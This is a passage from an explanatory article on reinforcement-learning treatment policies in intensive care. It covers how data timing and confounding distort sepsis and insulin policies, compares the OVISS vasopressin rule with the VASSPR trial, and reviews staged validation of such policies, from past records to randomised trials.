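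Long courses of treatment make the ranges much wider. A hidden factor that changes the odds by at most 20% at each of 18 decisions can distort a patient's total weight by a factor of up to $1.2^{18}$, or about 27.

### States that already contain the treatment's effect

Hospitals record measurements and doses at irregular times, and researchers usually group them into windows of equal length. A summary of a window, such as the average blood pressure, is available only when the window ends, after the doctor has already given the treatment for that window. If researchers use the summary as the state and the treatment as the action that followed it, they reverse the order of events.

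Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 mm Hg from 08:00 to 09:00. The doctor then starts norepinephrine, which keeps the pressure at 70 until noon. The four-hour average is 65, so the data pair norepinephrine with a pressure of 65. A policy trained on such pairs learns to give the drug at 65 and has few examples of anyone receiving it at 50. It also misses most of the drug's benefit, because the pressure appears to rise from 65 to 70 instead of from 50 to 70.

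Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo (2026) described this error in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Emory University, where Tang works, about 80% of the sepsis papers they reviewed contained it, including earlier work of their own. In their simulations, policies trained this way overtreated or undertreated in nearly half of patient states.

Pairing each summary with the treatment in the next window corrects this error. In the example, the measurements from 08:00 to 12:00 go with the treatment given from 12:00 to 16:00. Policies trained on the realigned data reduced simulated mortality by 8–10%, while those trained on the misaligned data did not change it.

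Emory University's account doesn't specify whether the 8–10% reduction in mortality is relative or absolute. If 22% of patients would otherwise die, as in the ICU-Sepsis simulator, mortality would fall to about 20% with a relative reduction and to 12–14% with an absolute one.

Keeping a policy close to the records doesn't correct misalignment, because the estimate of clinicians' behaviour comes from the same misaligned pairs. A policy that gave norepinephrine at 50 mm Hg would count as unusual, even though that is what the doctor did. Testing on held-out patients won't reveal the problem either if researchers prepare their data the same way.

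### Cause and effect within one window

Moving the treatment to the next window stops a policy from learning with measurements taken after its decision, but it doesn't restore the real order of events within a window. Suppose a patient's blood sugar averages 8 mmol/L between 04:00 and 08:00 and rises to 14 at 09:00, and a nurse responds by increasing the insulin at 09:14. The corrected data pair the extra insulin with the earlier value of 8. The reading of 14 falls in the same window as the insulin, so it becomes part of the next state, and the insulin seems to have raised the patient's blood sugar.

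Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens, using the corrected alignment throughout. Among 12,238 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV who received continuous insulin, they looked for high or low glucose readings followed by the appropriate change in dose. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one. Sorting the data into time windows reversed the apparent order of more than 70% of these pairs, and longer windows reversed more of them.

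This is because the delays are short. A reading and a response 14 minutes apart fall in the same one-hour window about 77% of the time, and in the same four-hour window about 94% of the time. Averaging also hid many episodes of high or low blood sugar and merged separate dose changes into one.

To find out whether this affects treatment, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of some animal studies. A program trained in the simulator played the part of a competent but imperfect clinician, adjusting insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The researchers trained policies on the resulting records and on versions with fixed steps of ten minutes, two hours and four hours, using 18 of the 30 virtual patients, and tested the policies on six others.

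CQL and IQL did best with the original timing and clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. With four-hour windows, every policy did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Behaviour cloning did especially badly with two-hour and four-hour windows, where nearly all its simulated patients reached blood sugar levels extreme enough to end the simulation early. This is direct evidence that staying close to distorted records is unsafe, because cloning copies the records most closely.

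Retrospective evaluation did not reveal the failure. On the data with two-hour or four-hour windows, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the policies achieved. Its predictions for CQL and IQL were reasonably accurate on the original records. The evaluation network had learned from the same reversed events as the policy, so it assigned high values to the same mistakes.

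These results concern insulin, so the 60% loss shouldn't be applied to sepsis or ventilation. Vasopressors also act within minutes, so a similar reversal is plausible, but its effect on survival is unknown. Frost and colleagues timed the simulated decisions at random, while real staff respond sooner to a deteriorating patient. They suggest the simulator may be more sensitive to lost information than real care because it tracks few measurements.

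Their remedy is to keep the real time between decisions. If $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision and $r$ is the discounted reward collected in between, the Q-value fits

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\, V(s')$$

instead of $r + \gamma V(s')$. A decision that lasts an hour then counts as one decision, with six times the delay of one that lasts ten minutes. Few researchers work this way. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data into regular steps.

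### Are shorter steps better for sepsis?

Shorter windows should help if long ones hide the order of events. Sun and Tang tested this on 18,377 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, using windows of one, two, four and eight hours. They paired each state with the treatment in the following window and trained BCQ the same way for every window length. They scaled the fluid levels to the window length, so a given level always represented the same rate of treatment.

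Policies with different time steps aren't directly comparable because each is normally tested on data prepared at its own step size. Sun and Tang therefore evaluated every policy on all four versions of the test data. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its choice for four steps. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour data, they combined repeated one-hour doses into a single action.

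The table shows patient survival, estimated by a form of weighted importance sampling, for policies that used a fixed estimate of clinicians' behaviour. Survival under clinicians' treatment was 94.1%.

| Policy's step | Survival on one-hour data | Effective sample | Survival on four-hour data | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8% | 48 | 94.9% | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3% | 47 | 94.9% | 163 |
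| 4 hours | 97.6% | 26 | 94.9% | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3% | 50 | 94.4% | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour policies gave the best and most stable results overall, but the survival estimates alone don't establish this. The four-hour policy has the highest figure in the table, though it rests on the equivalent of only 26 patients. On the four-hour data, the policies are almost indistinguishable. The confidence intervals overlap widely, and the ranking changed when a neural network estimated clinicians' behaviour during training.

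Shorter steps also make evaluation harder. With about 2,750 test patients, the one-hour policy had an effective sample size of 48 on one-hour data but 341 on eight-hour data. Researchers who shorten the steps to keep events in order may therefore be less able to tell whether the policy improved.

The study gives good reason to treat the usual four-hour step as a choice that needs justification. It can't show which step would save the most patients, because nobody used the policies in treatment. Sun and Tang add that many of the policies had very different dosing patterns from clinicians, which may make the policies less useful.

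### Other hospitals and later years

Even if researchers correct the timing, a policy learned at one hospital may not suit another, because the patients may differ in ways that the state doesn't show. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges* (2022), a study of an early warning score, found septic shock in 31.3% of sepsis cases at a hospital in Utrecht and 23.3% in MIMIC-III. The time patients took to develop shock also differed. Unless the state fully describes severity, the same recorded values can carry different risks at different hospitals.

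Doctors' habits can also reverse the apparent effect of a drug. In the 1,000-patient example, the first hospital's doctors gave the drug mostly to people with mottled skin, and survival was 56% with it and 79% without. Suppose a second hospital has identical patients but follows a protocol that assigns the drug regardless of appearance. Its records would show 74% survival with the drug and 67% without. A policy learned at the first hospital would withhold the drug, while one learned at the second would give it. When records from two hospitals differ this much, hidden confounding is one of the first explanations to check.

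Hospitals also measure different things. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) moved a reward model from Boston's MIMIC-IV database to 4,404 intensive care patients in Amsterdam. The Dutch database had no values for two clotting tests, carbon dioxide or a score of earlier illnesses, so the researchers trained a second reward model on the Boston data, using only variables found in both databases, and transferred that one. They then trained new policies on the Amsterdam data, so the study tested whether the reward model transferred but did not test a finished policy at a new hospital.

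A variable with the same name can mean different things at different hospitals. A missing lactate value suggests that the patient seemed well if the hospital measures lactate only when doctors are worried, but it may only mean that the laboratory was busy if the hospital orders the test for everyone. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* warns that filling in missing values can erase this information. The definition of a diagnosis may also differ. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* applied the standard definition of sepsis to its MIMIC-III patients but used a label provided by the site for another group of 571 patients.

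Changes in care over time cause similar problems within a single hospital. The MIMIC-III records end in 2012, and doctors have since changed how they choose fluids, blood pressure targets and ventilator breath sizes. A policy that stays close to those records stays close to the care of that period, so a newer treatment may be out of distribution for the policy even if it is common today. Randomly dividing patients into training and test groups doesn't reveal this, because both groups contain the same mixture of years. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* recommends dividing patients by date and by hospital instead.

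Ren and Liao tested their sepsis policies on MIMIC-IV without retraining. HCT-RL, which includes CQL, still raised the vasopressor dose more when falling blood pressure came with other signs of shock, but MedDT now lowered it. The test is useful evidence about later records, but MIMIC-IV and the training database come from the same Boston hospital and overlap in time, so some test patients may also have been in the training data.

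EZ-Vent (the BCQ ventilation policy) and the AI Clinician were tested on records from other hospitals, which is a more demanding test. But if sicker patients receive more treatment at every hospital, the same confounding can recur in the new records and make a policy seem to transfer well.

Moving a policy from intensive care to an emergency department would be a larger change. New arrivals have few laboratory results and little recorded treatment, so many of the policy's inputs would be missing when doctors choose the first fluids. Ren and Liao cite recent work that found problems with using policies trained in intensive care in other clinical settings. Methods for such moves exist, but *Counterfactually Guided Off-policy Transfer in Clinical Settings* (2020) validated its method only on simulated data.

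The restriction also needs local data. Suppose doctors in Boston choose a certain dose for 30% of patients in some state, and doctors at a new hospital choose it for 2%. A BCQ threshold of 10% allows the dose if the behaviour policy is estimated from Boston's records and forbids it if the policy is estimated from the new hospital's. Re-estimating clinicians' behaviour locally would keep the learned policy within what local staff know how to do. But if they avoid the dose for a reason missing from their charts, the new records would need the same checks for confounding as the old ones.

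## What has been tested on patients

Measuring a policy's real effect requires a prospective study, in which the finished policy advises on treatment for new patients and researchers track their outcomes. Very few researchers have done one.

### Three trials among 50 studies

Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies published between 2016 and 2026. Three tested their policy in a trial on people, and two used a simulator. The other 45, including every study of sepsis or ventilation, evaluated their policies only on past records.

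One of the three trials, published in 2023 as *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, tested its policy in simulation, then in a blinded comparison with doctors' doses, and finally on 16 hospital patients, who received insulin according to the policy. Their average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and nobody had a severe episode of low blood sugar. But the trial had no control group, and glucose often falls in hospital anyway once staff adjust the insulin. Finding no severe episodes among 16 patients is also compatible with a true risk of up to 21%.

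Also in 2023, Gao, Schmidt and colleagues tested a policy on four people with Parkinson's disease who had implants that stimulate the brain with electrical pulses. During clinic visits, the policy controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation and used less energy. In 2026, Fan, Huang and colleagues published a pilot feasibility study of a digital treatment for urinary incontinence after prostate surgery. Such pilots test whether a treatment is practical and are usually too small to measure its benefit.

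Insulin and brain stimulation are easier to test than treatment for septic shock because staff can measure the effect of a change within hours or less and undo the change if it goes badly. In septic shock, the outcome that matters is death, which may come weeks after the decision.

Frost and colleagues report that the three trials used a custom model-based method, Q-learning and deep deterministic policy gradient, and they list no cost limit for any of them. The policies in their review that were designed around safety constraints, such as the Constraint Transformer and Multi-Objective SPIBB, appear only in the 45 retrospective studies. The review therefore contains no evidence from patients that a policy trained to meet a limit on harm still meets it when used in treatment.

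### OVISS, a learned rule for adding vasopressin

If norepinephrine doesn't raise a patient's blood pressure enough, doctors may add vasopressin, a hormone that also narrows the blood vessels. Trials had given them little guidance on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for the timing from hospital records.

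The rule for starting vasopressin was trained on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. It was tested on the records of 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The records from elsewhere came from MIMIC-IV, eICU and a Pennsylvania hospital group. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule chose whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

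Frost and colleagues list the algorithm as fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that refits the Q-values to the whole dataset in each round. Its standard form has no penalty for unfamiliar treatments and no cost limit. Unfamiliar treatments are less of a problem with two options than with 25 or 343, although few doctors start vasopressin in patients with mild shock.

The table compares the rule with clinicians' decisions for the 10,217 outside patients. All rows after the first give medians at the time vasopressin started.

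| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The biggest change under the rule would be giving the drug to nearly three times as many patients. It would also start the drug slightly sooner and at a much lower norepinephrine dose.

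To estimate the effect on mortality, Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which doctors did what the rule recommended with hours in which they did not, after weighting for recorded differences between patients. Agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% CI 0.73 to 0.91). If agreement caused the whole difference, it would lower a mortality of 33% to about 28.5%. Weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule in the combined validation data, but was inconclusive for the 628 Californian patients, where the difference in reward was 15 (interval −48 to 129).

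The mortality result depends on the team's analysis settings. When the team lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio changed to 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association was no longer statistically significant with two-hour time steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

Doctors started vasopressin in 2,362 patients for whom the rule would also have started it at some point, but the hour matched in only 338 (14%). The records therefore provide more evidence about roughly following the rule than about its precise timing.

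Even fairly modest hidden confounding could also explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means an unrecorded factor could account for the whole association if it made agreement with the rule 1.46 times as likely and divided the risk of death by 1.46. By the same formula, a value of about 1.27 would bring the upper confidence limit to 1. The data didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it, for example by draining an abscess. The team also suggests that patients given vasopressin early may have been monitored more closely, which could help them regardless of the drug's effect. They write that randomised trials are needed before bedside use.

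### A randomised trial of an earlier start

JAMA published VASSPR, a trial of vasopressin timing, in October 2026. Ithan Peltan of Intermountain Health and his colleagues ran it in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026), it enrolled 3,959 adults with septic shock between February 2024 and July 2025.

The trial randomised hospitals instead of individual patients, and each hospital switched between two strategies. One strategy recommended starting a fixed dose of vasopressin once the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the other recommended waiting until 0.4 µg/kg/min. HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) gives these results. The first row covers the patients whose treatment was more likely to differ between the strategies.

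| | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Received vasopressin | 68.0% | 42.7% |
| Median highest dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin (µg/kg/min) | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Died within 28 days | 31.8% | 33.0% |

Mortality was 1.2 percentage points lower with the early start. If the 3,959 patients had been split into two equal, independent groups, the 95% interval would run from about 4.1 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The true interval is probably wider because patients in the same hospital resemble one another, and it would be even wider if the death rates cover only some of the patients.

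The median number of days without kidney support was 29 under both strategies. This is weak evidence against the large kidney benefit in OVISS, where patients whose treatment matched the rule had about half the odds of needing such support. Most patients in septic shock never need it, so the median can stay at its maximum even if one strategy spares some patients dialysis.

Europa Press adds that cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with the early start, though the researchers found no significant effect on patients' outcomes. The shock is still a harm, and the OVISS reward doesn't count it directly. A designer could add it as a cost with its own limit.

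### What follows for the learned rule

VASSPR compared two fixed dose thresholds. It did not test the learned OVISS rule, which also uses the SOFA score, lactate, the time since shock began and other measurements. VASSPR began a year before Kalimouttou and colleagues published.

The rule would start vasopressin early in some patients and late in others. Among the patients for whom it recommends vasopressin, a quarter would get it at a norepinephrine dose of 0.08 or less, below the trial's lower threshold, and another quarter at 0.45 or more, above the higher threshold.

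The trial is also compatible with the mortality estimate from OVISS. The early strategy raised vasopressin use by 25 percentage points, while the rule would raise it by 56. If the rule's estimated 4.5-point reduction in mortality came entirely from treating more people, a 25-point increase in use would reduce mortality by about 2 points. That is well within the trial's rough interval, which also includes no effect.

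The trial does undermine the simplest argument for the rule, that patients generally do better when vasopressin starts at a lower norepinephrine dose. The median norepinephrine dose when vasopressin was started differed by 0.20 µg/kg/min between the trial's groups, slightly more than the 0.17 difference between the rule and clinicians, but there was no clear gain in survival. If the rule saves lives, it is probably by selecting the right patients for an early start, and only the observational data support that claim.

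Researchers could check the OVISS records against the trial by applying the same statistical method to the two VASSPR thresholds and seeing whether it also finds little difference. A large apparent benefit from starting at 0.1 would suggest that confounding is biasing the estimates, and would cast doubt on the 0.81 as well.

A direct test would randomise patients or hospitals to care with or without the rule's recommendations. A trial that randomises individual patients would need about 1,660 in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 33% to 28.5% with 80% power. If doctors acted on only half of the changes the rule recommends, the expected difference would halve and the trial would need about 6,800 in each group.

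### Whether doctors catch unsafe advice

Developers usually propose that a doctor approve each recommendation. For this to protect and help patients, doctors must recognise bad advice and act on good advice.

In a 2022 safety analysis of the AI Clinician, Festor and colleagues defined four hazards in sepsis treatment from expert opinion and earlier research, then looked for them in MIMIC-III data. For three of the hazards, the AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous decisions than doctors had made, and there was no significant difference for the fourth. The team then retrained the policy with a reward changed to discourage such decisions. The new version was safer by the same definitions, and its estimated performance was no worse.

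The comparison may be unfair to doctors, because withholding a vasopressor from a patient in comfort care could count as a hazardous decision. The retraining also worked through the reward, without the preset ceiling on hazardous decisions that a cost limit would impose. This kind of analysis can find only the hazards that someone has defined.

In a later study, Festor and colleagues gave 38 intensive care doctors treatment recommendations from an AI system in a simulated clinical setting. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe. Most doctors promptly rejected the unsafe ones, and many asked for a senior colleague's help. Eye tracking showed that they paid more attention to unsafe advice but did not go back to the usual clinical information to check it. A few accepted unsafe advice under the influence of an experimenter playing the bedside nurse.

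Doctors may be more likely to miss less obvious errors. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues showed 86 doctors patient cases on a computer and asked them to prescribe doses of two drugs. Seeing an AI suggestion changed the doses they chose, and adding a simple explanation did not increase its influence. A doctor will probably notice advice to stop norepinephrine at a pressure of 45 mm Hg. But MedDT's reversed response to rising lactate cut the dose by only about 15%, and a recommendation of 0.17 µg/kg/min where 0.20 would be right looks like ordinary practice.

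Some patients would receive unsafe treatment even if doctors caught most of the unsafe recommendations. For example, if 1% of recommendations were unsafe and doctors missed one in ten of those, about one patient in 56 would receive at least one unsafe treatment over 18 decisions.

Doctors also override reasonable advice. Under the higher-threshold strategy in VASSPR, the median dose before vasopressin was 0.34, so at least half of the patients who got the drug received it before the dose reached the recommended 0.4. That rule had only one number, and doctors have less to go on when deciding whether to agree with a learned policy that has dozens of inputs.

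### Silent running

A hospital can run the policy silently before showing its advice to doctors. The policy calculates recommendations from live data, but the staff treating the patient don't see them, so a bad recommendation can't hurt anyone.

Silent running is good at finding problems with data. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 08:00 and the laboratory reports the lactate at 08:50. If the archive files the result under 08:00, a policy tested on the archive can use it for a decision at 08:30. In live use, the policy would have to rely on an older value at that time. Silent running also reveals broken connections to monitors and variables that hospitals record differently.

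A hospital can also check how the policy would behave with its current patients by counting how often a patient falls outside the support of the training records, how often a recommendation exceeds a dose cap and how often doctors chose a different treatment. If 20% of its current patients fall outside the support, compared with 2% in the training hospital's records, the policy isn't ready for use at the new hospital.

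Silent running can't show whether following the policy's advice would help. Patients receive the treatment their doctors choose, so any estimate of the policy's effect is still off-policy evaluation, with the same weaknesses. Silent running also misses state drift. If a policy would give a litre of fluid at every step but the doctor stops after three litres, the policy is never tested on a patient who has received nine.

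### Which failures each stage can find

The stages build on one another because each exposes failures that the earlier ones miss.

| Stage | Failures it can find | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Extreme doses, unusual recommendations | Hidden confounding, errors shared by training and test data |
| Simulated patients | Immediate harm, mistakes that compound | Anything the simulator leaves out |
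| Doctors in a simulation | Unsafe advice that doctors accept | Effects on real patients |
| Silent running | Late or missing data, unfamiliar patients, broken dose rules | Effects of following the advice, state drift |
| Supervised use in a few patients | Frequent or immediate harm, early signs of state drift | Rare harm, changes in survival |
| Randomised trial | Worse survival, average harm above a limit | Harm too rare for the trial's size, problems specific to other hospitals |

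Researchers can measure a policy's costs in patients it has helped to treat only during supervised use and randomised trials. These stages also need far fewer patients than studies of past records do. In the earlier example of a 1-hour limit on low blood pressure, finding 384 patients whose care matched the policy meant searching some 21,000 records. A trial would need only 384 patients if doctors followed the policy at every step. If they often override it, the trial measures the harm from the policy and the doctors together. A hospital needs this combined figure, though it may be a poor measure of the policy alone.

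IntelliLung, the European ventilation project, follows a staged plan of this kind. On a project poster, Yousuf and Li list a clinician review of recommendations on past data, and shadow deployment, their term for silent running. They say hospitals in Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain would use the system. They also report that it matched or outperformed clinicians in animal tests, but they give no figures. Animal tests can show what a setting does to a living lung within hours, while a heart and lung simulator can only predict it.

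The poster describes the project as a proof of concept and reports no results from the shadow deployment or from treating patients. Shadow deployment could show how often the policy proposes unsafe settings for current patients. The project's published reward is flawed because it gives credit for ventilator-free days before a death, and finding out whether this leads to more deaths would take a randomised trial that compares survival, not a shadow deployment.
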